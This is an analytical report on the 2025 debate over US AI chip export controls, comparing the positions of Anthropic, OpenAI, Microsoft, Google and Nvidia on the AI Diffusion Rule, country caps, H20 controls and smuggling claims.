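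They also disputed the claim that countries would turn to Chinese chips instead. They argued that countries would accept American conditions because American chips were better. In their view, Huawei's Ascend chips were much less capable than Nvidia's best, and China might not be able to make enough of them even for itself. As evidence, they wrote that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China, and that the head of ASML, the largest maker of chipmaking equipment, expected restrictions on such equipment to keep China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip manufacturing.

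This reply works better for security standards than for caps. A country that badly wants American chips has a reason to meet a security standard, and can buy them once it does. Good conduct does not let a country buy more than its cap. Unless it negotiates a higher limit with the US government, it has to wait, rent from an American cloud company or look for another supplier, however good American chips are. Microsoft later based its case on this difference between standards and caps.

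### Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls

On 29 January, Amodei published an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which concluded that chip controls had become more important. He was responding to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that seemed to many people to have shown that the controls did not work. DeepSeek had said that training one of its models cost only about $6 million. NBC DFW reported that its app had reached the top of Apple's App Store and that its success had shaken American share prices.

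Amodei began by arguing that DeepSeek's achievement was smaller than it looked. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. But those American models had not cost billions either. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek's saving was several-fold rather than several-hundred-fold.

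Cheaper training also did not make chips less valuable, in his view. All else being equal, more training makes a model smoothly better at a wide range of tasks. A developer that cuts its training costs to a fifth can spend the savings on a better model and will still want as many chips as it can get.

Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China could obtain millions of chips, he expected what he called a bipolar world. Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control* quotes his fear that China would then direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China could not obtain the chips, he thought that only the United States and its allies would have such models,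 at least for a time, and that they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. 404 Media quotes him as calling well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

According to a set of reading notes on the essay, *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei believed that DeepSeek's stock included chips that the United States had not banned but should, and others that smugglers had probably brought in. The unbanned chips must have been mostly H20s, so Anthropic's chief executive was also asking the government to stop Nvidia from selling a product that was still legal.

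Amodei's figure of millions of chips also suggests how the country caps could have limited smuggling. With a cap of about 50,000 H100s per country, smuggling a million would have required diverting every chip that 20 countries could license, or combining a very large number of small orders, which did not count towards the caps. Without caps, a single country with weak enforcement could have supplied all of them.

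#### How strong the argument is

On the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because scarcity had pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's lag of seven to ten months is what one would expect if the controls had held it back, but they could also have made little difference, since nobody knows how DeepSeek would have done with all the chips it wanted. DeepSeek had also stockpiled Nvidia chips for years before the controls took effect, according to an analyst cited in Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race* (2025).

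China might also make the chips itself. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that export controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". It reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he had become less worried about the controls. Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Ren had an incentive to sound confident in front of Xi, but CSIS advised taking the forecast seriously.

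Amodei's argument can hold even if China eventually makes its own chips, because the controls only have to last until the United States and its allies have built the decisive systems. It therefore depends heavily on his timetable. A delay of a few years is enough if those systems arrive in 2027, but may achieve little if they arrive in 2035. The argument also assumes that China could not steal the finished models. Even with few chips, China could learn from a stolen model and use it for the most valuable tasks, though it could run the model for only a limited number of users.

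The policy Amodei recommended would have weakened DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic, so Anthropic had a commercial motive to support it. Amodei denied that controls were a way to avoid competition, and NBC DFW quoted him as saying that he did not see DeepSeek's people "themselves as adversaries". He held his position before DeepSeek's success, having recommended securing the chip supply in his Senate testimony of July 2023, when few people in Washington had heard of DeepSeek.

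### Microsoft in January and February

Microsoft's first reaction was calm. On 13 January its president, Brad Smith, expressed confidence that Microsoft could "comply fully" with the strict security requirements and still supply its customers abroad, Swanson reported in the *New York Times*. In that statement he neither endorsed the rule nor mentioned the country caps. Microsoft had some reason to be calm, since Freifeld listed it, with Google and Amazon, among the cloud providers that could seek a universal authorisation, which would have freed it from the caps.

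On 27 February, Smith published a very different assessment. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he asked the government to:

- abolish the caps on quantity;
- stop placing American allies and partners in the second tier;
- simplify the rule;
- keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers may use AI;
- give the Commerce Department enough resources to approve applications quickly and to act against diversion.

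Smith asked for an amended rule. He wrote that the United States needed "an AI diffusion rule" that would let companies invest abroad, whereas Nvidia rejected the rule entirely.

Smith's main argument was that the caps made governments and companies in Tier 2 countries doubt that they could buy more capacity later if they moved their work to Microsoft's data centres. This doubt, he wrote, would drive them towards Chinese suppliers, and China's AI industry could then spread as its 5G equipment had done a decade earlier. He also argued that the rule discouraged exports of American goods while Trump was pressing Europe to buy more of them. His example was Microsoft's newly announced $700 million expansion of its data centres in Poland, which would use electrical generators made in Indiana.

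The Polish example does not show that the limits would have stopped Microsoft. Smith put the company's spending on AI infrastructure at $80 billion for the year. With a universal authorisation, Microsoft could have placed 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. If computing power follows spending, that would have allowed:

0.07 × $80 billion = $5.6 billion

This is eight times the Polish investment. The comparison is rough, because the limit applied to existing as well as new computing power, and because data-centre budgets also cover land and buildings. Smith also wrote that more than half of the $80 billion would be spent in the United States, so the requirement to keep half of Microsoft's computing power there was unlikely to hurt the company either. The 25 per cent limit for all Tier 2 countries combined might have mattered more, but he gave no figures for it.

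Some of his other examples are weaker than they look. He named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the nine "friends" that the rule had put in Tier 2, but exports to both had required licences since the October 2023 controls. The restriction was new for Poland, Switzerland and India, so his complaint that Washington had downgraded them is stronger.

#### What could explain the shift

Smith's January and February positions overlap more than the headlines suggested, since he accepted the security standards in January and still wanted to keep them in February. But his January assurance that Microsoft could meet its customers' needs around the world is hard to reconcile with his February case, which rested on those customers' fear that it could not.

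Microsoft may have learned of customers' worries about the rule in the six weeks between. Smith had visited Warsaw the week before he wrote, and described Polish leaders asking why their country was in the second tier. Such worries can hurt a supplier's business even if the supplier thinks they are exaggerated, and a company would only discover them after the rule came out.

A simpler explanation is the change of government, which probably accounts for the timing and much of the wording of Smith's post. Criticism in January would have been aimed at an administration with a week left in office. By late February, the people who could change the rule were in place and were considering it. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Trump administration was looking at even tougher controls, while Bajwa reported for Reuters that officials were weighing stronger and simpler rules. Smith opened his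 post by praising a speech by Vice-President Vance and presented the caps as a threat to Trump's priorities. GZERO Media contrasted Smith's response with that of Nvidia, which had attacked the rule at once.

The February proposal would also have suited Microsoft's business well. The caps it wanted removed limited its growth abroad. The security standards cost money, but Microsoft, given its size, can spread the expense over many data centres, which smaller competitors cannot do. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, since Amodei and Pottinger wanted similar standards and neither runs a cloud company. Smith has also kept making the argument about confidence. In July 2026, after the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model, he told Fortune (2026) that foreigners would not buy American services without "certainty of supply".

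Google, which would have qualified for the same authorisation, criticised the rule in its AI Action Plan submission in March, saying it placed "disproportionate burdens" on cloud providers. SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules* contrasted this with Microsoft's confidence in January. That contrast was already out of date, since Microsoft had asked for the caps to be removed about two weeks before Google's submission.

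### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Smith and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Citing an unnamed source, Axios (2025) reported that morning that the administration would scrap the rule and planned to issue new guidance within a few months. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed Trump's decision in his opening statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official record, 2025). With the rule unlikely to survive, the main question for the witnesses was what should replace it.

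They faced a friendly audience. Cruz told them that the rule would have crippled American companies' ability to sell AI abroad and handed important markets to China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, had joined him in urging the Biden administration not to adopt it. She also wanted American chips to spread widely, with checks to keep them out of China. The other two witnesses, Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, warned that countries without access to American technology would use something else. All four companies sell American AI chips or depend on them, and no witness was there to defend the caps, so the hearing shows what the companies wanted but did little to test their claims.

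#### Smith's testimony

In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) repeated the February proposal to drop the caps and keep the security standards. He still spoke of revising the rule, although the administration was about to abandon all of it, including the standards.

Smith based his comparison with 5G on the history of telecommunications equipment. American and European companies such as Lucent and Nokia had once set the standards. Then Huawei improved its products, the Chinese government subsidised their sale, especially in developing countries, and many national networks came to depend on them. Smith expected AI to follow the same pattern, with the "fastest first mover" probably winning, because countries tend to stay with the platform they build on. He saw early signs that China was preparing to repeat its success by offering developing countries subsidised chips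 and promising to build data centres for them.

The comparison has a weak point, because Smith himself described the chips that China was offering as scarce. Huawei could supply as much telecommunications equipment as its customers ordered, but a subsidy is of limited use to a seller that does not have enough to sell. Smith also told the committee that China would struggle to match the scale of American private investment abroad. That is compatible with his warning about China only if the caps, rather than money or technology, were holding American companies back. The risk he described would grow with Chinese production, so it is a better argument against permanent caps than against caps for the two or three years that BIS had set out.

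He was open about Microsoft's stake. The company was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries and had partnerships with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and with investment funds that together hoped to raise up to $100 billion. The Emirates were in Tier 2, so the caps affected one of Microsoft's most important foreign partnerships.

#### Altman's testimony

Altman did not discuss the rule or export controls in his prepared statement. He described a new programme, OpenAI for Countries, in which OpenAI would help foreign governments build data centres. In return, those governments would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion US infrastructure project. When a senator asked how to encourage investment at home, Altman added that other countries should be able to build with American technology and be "in our orbit".

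Cruz then asked about a replacement for the rule, noting that Nvidia wanted American chips to be available everywhere, while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced ones. Altman supported rescinding the rule but agreed that some constraints were needed, according to a summary by the Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington consultancy. He thought the United States should try to lead the spread of AI rather than try to stop it.

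OpenAI still had an interest in strict controls on China, but it now had more reason to oppose limits on chip exports to other countries. Limits on how many H100s Poland or India could import had mattered little to OpenAI when it sold only access to its models, but it was now helping governments to build data centres, which need those chips. Altman's support for the rescission fits this new business, just as Smith's opposition to the caps fits Microsoft's. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a notable change in Altman's attitude to regulation in general. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and now he joined the other witnesses in urging light regulation.

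Chip exports may not have been the top priority for Smith or Altman. When Senator Tim Sheehy asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what they needed from the government to win the AI race, Smith answered "more electricians" and then "broader AI education", and Altman asked for "sensible policy" and help with the supply chain. Five days after the hearing, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

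## Submissions to the White House AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump ordered his advisers to draw up an AI Action Plan. The White House invited public suggestions for the plan, due by 15 March, two months before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic sent its submission on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs on 13 March. Microsoft also sent one. No submission from Nvidia has been found.

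The companies had mostly chosen when and where to speak about chip exports. For the AI Action Plan, they answered the same question from the same office within about a week, with the same export rule in place, so differences between their requests are more likely to reflect differences in what they wanted.

### The terms of the request

The submissions responded to the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), which the National Science Foundation issued for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Responding was voluntary, and each institution could send one response of up to 15 pages. The foundation asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and listed about 20 possible topics, including chips and, at the end, export controls. A company that skipped export controls may therefore have had strong views on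 them but put other matters first.

The 15-page limit only partly explains how much space the companies gave to export controls, since Anthropic and Google both had room to say more. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, used all 15 pages, about three of them on export controls. Anthropic (2025) used ten pages, with just over one on export controls. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long and has fewer words on export controls than on the review of wrongly granted patents.

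Because the government might publish the responses, the National Science Foundation asked companies to leave out business secrets. This excluded some of the best evidence they could have offered OSTP, such as the confidential sales figures that BIS accepts with comments on a rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave no figures for lost sales in their export sections.

The audience also shaped the wording. The foundation had described the plan's purpose as sustaining and enhancing American "AI dominance" and sparing private companies needless burdens. OpenAI opened by quoting Trump's order, and Google quoted both the order and Vice-President Vance. Anthropic traced the chip controls to Trump's first term, as Amodei had in January. Such phrases are weak evidence of what a company believes, and its specific requests are better evidence.

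On the day Anthropic filed its submission, Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also planned to meet officials and congressional Republicans the following week to argue for stronger export controls. Nobody has published what they asked for in those meetings.

### Which countries could buy chips, and how many

The companies disagreed most sharply about Tier 2, the roughly 120 countries whose chip imports the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped. OpenAI wanted to move most of these countries out of the tier, while Anthropic wanted to keep the tier and close gaps in its limits.

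OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but changing the criteria for each. Tier 1 would include American allies and any other country that committed to "democratic AI principles", as defined by the US government, and posed a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier 2 would shrink to countries with a history of failing to stop diversion to Tier 3. Tier 3 would consist of China and a small group of countries aligned with it. Few of the 120 countries in the existing Tier 2 have a known record of diversion, so most could probably have moved to Tier 1 by making the commitment.

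Under these tests, a country with no record of diversion does not belong in OpenAI's Tier 2, but it does not qualify for Tier 1 either if its government will not commit to democratic principles or if smugglers seem likely to move there next. OpenAI did not say where it would place such a country.

OpenAI also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". It listed this among its measures for Tier 1, where the rule had set no caps, but it wanted the same measures for Tier 2, which would have removed the caps there. Instead of caps, OpenAI suggested letting a company in a Tier 2 country import advanced chips if it met the Tier 1 security requirements, accepted extra controls on how it was run, and used technical protections against diversion. Microsoft had similarly argued for standards without caps in its February blog post.

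OpenAI stated its commercial reasoning openly. Using terms from sales planning, Lehane defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" as the countries that would prefer to build on American AI. He wanted the government to win over as many of those countries as possible. In March, OpenAI had asked the government to keep the diffusion rule's three-tier structure. By May, it was offering to help foreign governments build data centres, which the rule's caps would have limited, and Altman supported rescinding the rule.

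#### Anthropic's two changes for Tier 2

Anthropic asked for no change to the tiers or the caps. One of its requests concerned the small-order exception, which let a Tier 2 buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence. Anthropic put the price of such an order at about $40 million and pointed out that these orders did not count towards the caps. The danger is easy to work out. To collect as many chips as a whole country's cap allowed, a smuggler would have needed this many front companies:

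50,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 30

At $40 million each, the chips would have cost $1.2 billion, which a leading AI developer could afford much more easily than a criminal could.

Anthropic did not propose a new number. It acknowledged that the exception served legitimate businesses, and it wanted the End-User Review Committee, a body of officials from several departments, to weigh these businesses' needs against the risk of smuggling. It slightly overstated the problem by writing that these orders could proceed "without review". The orders needed no approval, but exporters had to notify BIS of any shipment above roughly 200 H100s, so BIS would have had some chance of noticing a cluster of suspicious buyers.

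Anthropic also asked the US government to require countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign a government-to-government agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Each country would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, take measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The AI Diffusion Rule already encouraged agreements, since a country that signed one could have its cap doubled, but Anthropic wanted to make them a condition of hosting these data centres.

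Anthropic would have made a company that wanted to install 60,000 H100s in a country with a record of smuggling wait until that country's government signed an agreement. OpenAI would have let the company buy the chips once the company itself met the security conditions. Involving the government has an advantage, because it can police its ports and prosecute smugglers, which a data-centre owner can't do. But if the government negotiated slowly or refused to sign, even a well-guarded data centre could be delayed or blocked.

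Because Anthropic's proposed condition did not exempt data centres owned by American companies, read literally it would have applied to Microsoft and Google. The rule's universal authorisation would have let both companies build in such countries without an agreement. Google had invested in Anthropic, so the condition could have hurt one of Anthropic's backers.

#### Google's complaint

Google wrote that the rule might undermine American competitiveness by placing "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud companies. It supported the security goals but feared the effects could be counterproductive. It did not mention tiers or caps, or say which burdens it meant. It may have meant the requirement to keep at least half of a company's computing power in the United States, because that applied only to American companies.

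Google's complaint covered the Biden administration's AI export rules in general and gave the AI Diffusion Rule as an example. Its wording therefore included the October 2023 controls, on which Google had left almost no public record. This is weak evidence that Google objected to those controls, because they did not regulate cloud rental and matched the complaint less closely.

In a blog post about its submission, Google asked for controls that would let America "export and provide AI services in foreign markets". The request closely matches Google's business, since it sells cloud services. Google did not ask the government to repeal the rule. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) wrote that Google did not like the rule "at all", which is stronger than anything in the submission.

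### Chips for China

Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China. It conceded that the H20 does worse than the H100 in the initial training of a model. But it wrote that the H20 excels at generating text, and that the newest training methods depend heavily on text generation.

The training method it meant is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt the same problem many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A model writes text in small pieces, and for each piece the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Memory speed, which total processing performance (TPP) does not measure, can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed, so a chip under the October 2023 limits could still be very useful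 for this kind of training.

Anthropic did not say how BIS should define the chips it controlled. BIS could have covered the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, by lowering a TPP threshold to 2,300. Nvidia might then have designed a slightly slower chip with the same fast memory. A limit on memory speed would have fitted Anthropic's reasoning better.

OpenAI made a vaguer version of the same suggestion. It wrote that the government "could" extend its controls on China to advanced chips needed for reinforcement learning and large-scale inference (running a trained model for users). The H20 fits that description, though OpenAI did not name it. OpenAI went further than Anthropic by also suggesting controls on the components used to make AI chips and data centres.

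Neither company sold the H20, and both competed with Chinese developers who used it, so the controls they recommended would have cost them little. Nvidia would have lost sales. But organisations without a competing product made the same request. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, used AI to sort all the responses and found that 194 of the 4,784 recommendations from organisations concerned export controls. Most were for stronger or more effective controls, and new limits on chips like the H20 were a recurring theme. These counts are a poor measure of industry opinion, because think tanks wrote about export controls more than other groups did.

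Anthropic wrote that the existing export controls had "effectively constrained" America's rivals from making significant advances in AI. A week later, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's success showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Both companies recommended or suggested more controls. Both claims can be true, since controls may slow a rival that is still catching up, but neither company offered evidence of how far China would have got without them.

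#### Bans on Huawei chips

Only OpenAI also wanted to limit what other countries could buy from China. It asked the United States to coordinate "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). It also suggested requiring data centres in Tier 1 countries to exclude Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

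Such a ban answers the claim that countries will turn to Huawei's chips when Washington limits their supply, because a country that has banned those chips cannot use them as a substitute. Its government would want to be confident of getting American chips before giving up that alternative, so it would be much easier to persuade if the US also removed the caps, as OpenAI proposed. Anthropic did not request a similar ban, and its proposals left in place the caps that worried such governments.

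The ban would also have helped OpenAI directly by bringing it customers. Meyer reported that many people read the passage on models as an attack on DeepSeek, whose models anyone could download for free. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without citing a source. There may still be a sound security case against running critical systems on Chinese models.

Google did not discuss China in its export section at all. It brought up the country when it wrote about patents.

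### Enforcement, safeguards in chips and model weights

Anthropic and Google both asked for more resources for BIS, but neither named a sum. Anthropic wanted money for enforcement, which it said the controls needed to work. Google wanted less smuggling too, and suggested that BIS use AI to monitor supply chains, but it also asked for faster licensing. The difference matters because BIS could spend a larger budget on investigators or on staff who process license applications, and cloud companies benefit mainly from the licensing staff.

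OpenAI did not mention BIS's funding, though its plan would have given the government much more work than the country caps, which required little more than counting chips. Officials would have had to judge the democratic commitments of dozens of countries, decide when a Tier 2 country was ready to move up, and check the security of individual buyers.

OpenAI was the only one of the three to propose building safeguards against diversion into the chips themselves. These "hardware-enabled mechanisms", as OpenAI called them, might, for example, make a chip report its rough location or stop working outside an approved data centre. OpenAI wanted the government to encourage companies to develop them and bring them to market quickly.

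It thereby acknowledged that limits built into chips were not yet ready for wide use, but cited them as an example of the protections a Tier 2 buyer might need before importing chips. If BIS had required them immediately, buyers would have had to wait for the technology, but waiving them would have left less to replace the caps. Nvidia would also have had to do most of the design work, and its industry association had told BIS in January 2024 that built-in limits would make foreign buyers distrust American chips. Google suggested joint research on chip security, but as part of protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

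On model weights, Anthropic strongly recommended "appropriate export restrictions" on certain models without saying which. OpenAI wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it abroad. Google did not address the question. OpenAI may have doubted the need for a control that Anthropic welcomed because it had a greater interest in foreign data centres and would want to run its models in them. Their basic business model cannot explain the difference, since both companies kept the weights of their best models unpublished and the rule's control on weights applied to them in much the same way.

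Anthropic also addressed a weakness in Amodei's January argument for chip controls, that China might steal the models it lacked the chips to train. It wrote that the theft of even one leading model could seriously damage the whole export control system. It asked the government to share threat intelligence with AI companies, speed up security clearances, and set security standards for the data centres where companies train and run models. It wanted the government to encourage better security through its purchasing rules, which would have bound only companies that wanted federal business. This was gentler than its proposal for chip buyers in Tier 2.

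### What is known about Microsoft and Nvidia

Press summaries of Microsoft's submission do not mention chip controls. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) drew on a summary of the filing and listed investment in infrastructure, training in AI skills, access to data, faster permits for data centres and energy projects, and protection against AI fraud. After the government released the responses on 24 April, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* gave a similar list and added more American manufacturing of AI hardware.

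Microsoft may have included a paragraph on exports that the summaries left out, but it was probably not prominent. Axios's reporters were evidently looking for the subject, since the same article reported what Google, Mozilla and IBM wanted from export controls. Microsoft may also have seen no need to repeat its position, which Brad Smith had set out in detail in a blog post two weeks earlier.

Meyer's comparison in Fortune can easily mislead on this point. He wrote that the big AI companies "all urged" the administration to revise the rule, and described Microsoft's wishes alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft had not yet published its submission, and Meyer explained in brackets that he had taken its position from the blog post. The post is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but it does not show that Microsoft put the request in its submission.

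It is unclear whether Nvidia made a submission. Axios, PYMNTS and Meyer do not mention one. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates, and about 93 per cent came from individuals, according to IFP. A submission from Nvidia would surely have interested reporters, but the press covered only a small share of the organisations that responded. Nvidia had already publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January.

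Each company was limited to one response, but companies could also speak through groups. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Nvidia, sent its own response on copyright. The four companies were willing to take a common position on that subject, although they disagreed about chips.

### The five companies side by side

In the table, "not addressed" means that the company did not raise the matter as a question of export policy in its submission.

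| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | No change requested | Keep three; move most countries into Tier 1 | Not addressed | Not in press summaries | No known submission |
| Caps and quantities | Keep caps; lower the small-order exception; require agreements for large sites in high-risk countries | Remove country caps | Not addressed | Not in press summaries | No known submission |
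| China | Control the H20 | Keep controls; possibly add chips for inference and reinforcement learning; seek bans on Huawei chips abroad | Not addressed | Not in press summaries | No known submission |
| Enforcement funding | More for BIS | Not addressed | More for BIS, with faster licensing | Not in press summaries | No known submission |
| Safeguards in chips | Not addressed | Develop them; use them in Tier 2 | Not addressed | Not in press summaries | No known submission |
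| Model weights | Control certain weights | Balanced controls, "if any" | Not addressed | Not in press summaries | No known submission |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither sold chips nor rented out computing power, made nearly all the detailed requests. The companies whose sales the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most directly were vague, silent or absent, but this does not mean that they cared less. A company with objections to particular clauses had good reason to save them for BIS, which could rewrite the rule and was taking comments on it until 15 May, with no 15-page limit and with protection for confidential figures. Google told OSTP that it planned to do this. Anthropic listed its requests to OSTP in a page, then argued for them at greater length in its comment to BIS in April.

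## Formal comments on the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025 and had received 67 by mid-May. Its public entry for the rule gives that count but doesn't name the commenters. Of the five companies, only Anthropic is known to have commented in its own name. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia almost certainly belongs, also commented. Anthropic wanted BIS to keep and tighten the rule, while the association wanted BIS to rethink it.

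### Anthropic's case for the rule

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is dated 29 April, just over two weeks before companies had to comply. Anthropic argued that computing power determines what AI can do, that Chinese companies are short of it, that export limits will keep data centres in America, and that requiring export licences for chips worldwide will make them harder to smuggle.

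Anthropic based its point about computing power on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves fairly predictably with its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. According to figures Anthropic cited, the computation used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, while the power of AI chips had doubled about every two years. At that rate, chips would have become only about 90 times more powerful over the 13 years, so most of the growth must have come from using far more chips for longer. A limit on the number of chips can therefore hold back even a developer with excellent engineers.

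Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as evidence that China is short of computing power. Liang named "the embargo on high-end chips" as DeepSeek's main constraint. He also said that Chinese companies need twice as much computing power as American ones for the same result, or up to four times as much when differences in data efficiency are included. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary published the next day, goes further than the quotation by attributing this gap to the chip restrictions. A shortage of chips reduces a company's computing power, but it does not by itself raise the amount needed for a given result. Liang seems to have been describing a gap in training methods.

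Anthropic also cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that American developers had increased their training computation fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese developers threefold. The slower Chinese growth began before the first chip controls of October 2022, so the controls may have prolonged it but cannot have started it.

Anthropic compared Chinese and American chips by energy efficiency. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, does half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Huawei had improved by 14 per cent on this measure since 2019, and Nvidia by 167 per cent since 2020. But a customer in Poland or India who could not get H100s would compare the Ascend with the H100. Anthropic listed the Ascend at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 79 per cent of the H100's speed. That makes it a usable substitute on speed alone, so the argument that Tier 2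 countries would not turn to Huawei depends on supply and software. Anthropic cited reports that only a fifth of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that DeepSeek thought Chinese hardware and software were years away from being a viable alternative.

Anthropic expected the gap to widen, writing that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. The figure is plausible for China. The threshold of 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP) lies just below Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020, and if chips double in power every two years, a tenfold gain takes about six and a half years, or roughly from 2020 to 2027. But the October controls had already imposed that threshold on China, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not change it. This part of the argument therefore supports the older controls rather than the new rule.

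### Keeping data centres in America

Anthropic began its argument for limiting exports to friendly countries with industries that the United States had lost. According to the comment, the American share of world chip production fell from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the solar panel industry and 80 per cent of lithium-ion battery manufacturing capacity. Anthropic feared that the United States would lose data centres too. It wrote that some governments would offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build in their countries, and that the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years.

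The comparison is loose because Chinese companies took the solar and battery markets from American competitors, while a data centre that Microsoft builds in Poland still belongs to Microsoft and runs on American-designed chips. An industry can build some of its data centres abroad without losing its market to a rival. The serious risks are that a foreign government could interfere with the site, or that the United States could lack computing power at home in a crisis.

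Anthropic's stronger argument was that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build at full speed both in the US and abroad, so a chip sent abroad is one that an American data centre does not get. It also wrote that short supply was limiting American AI developers. Anthropic is one of those developers and rents computing power, which fewer exports would probably have made cheaper or easier to get. This is the clearest commercial interest in the comment, and it applies as much to exports to allies as to exports to China.

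Anthropic credited both the country caps and the requirement to keep computing power at home with preventing the move abroad. The caps would have done little to limit the total. With about 120 countries in Tier 2 and roughly 50,000 H100s for each, they allowed:

120 × 50,000 = 6 million H100s

That covers the period to the end of 2027 and excludes small orders and chips for authorised data-centre companies. The caps would mainly have stopped very large clusters from being concentrated in one country, such as a Gulf state with cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. The requirement that American cloud companies keep half of their computing power in the United States served Anthropic's purpose more directly.

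Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar argument after the rule ended. In July 2025, they asked the Secretaries of Commerce and State to preserve, in any replacement, incentives for companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States (Warren and Rounds 2025).

### The smuggling cases and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic wanted a licence requirement in every country because Chinese companies were setting up shell companies in third countries faster than American officials could identify them. It cited several smuggling cases as evidence, some much stronger than others.

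One of them involved 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million, which a South Korean company sent to China between August 2020 and August 2023. Anthropic presented it as a major operation, but the price shows that these were not leading AI chips:

$12 million ÷ 53,000 ≈ $226 per chip

Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic priced 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each, roughly a hundred times as much. The operation also began more than two years before the first AI chip controls.

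Anthropic also wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs with live lobsters. For the baby bump, it cited a December 2022 report about a woman who faked a pregnancy to carry more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors through customs. Those chips are made for personal computers. The lobster shipment contained Nvidia GPUs, according to the headline Anthropic cited, but Anthropic did not say which model, and the term "GPU" also covers gaming cards.

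Nvidia publicly criticized Anthropic's blog post. Fortune reported that a spokesperson said American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in the ways the post described. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA's Criticism of Anthropic* adds that Nvidia accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition. The criticism was unusual because Anthropic used Nvidia's hardware for its models.

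Nvidia was right to doubt that the baby bump story involved AI chips. Anthropic's wording was literally accurate, since it wrote "processors" for the baby bump and "GPUs" for the lobsters, but most people reading a comment on AI chips would assume that both stories were about them. Nvidia had misled readers in a similar way in January, when it wrote that the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs.

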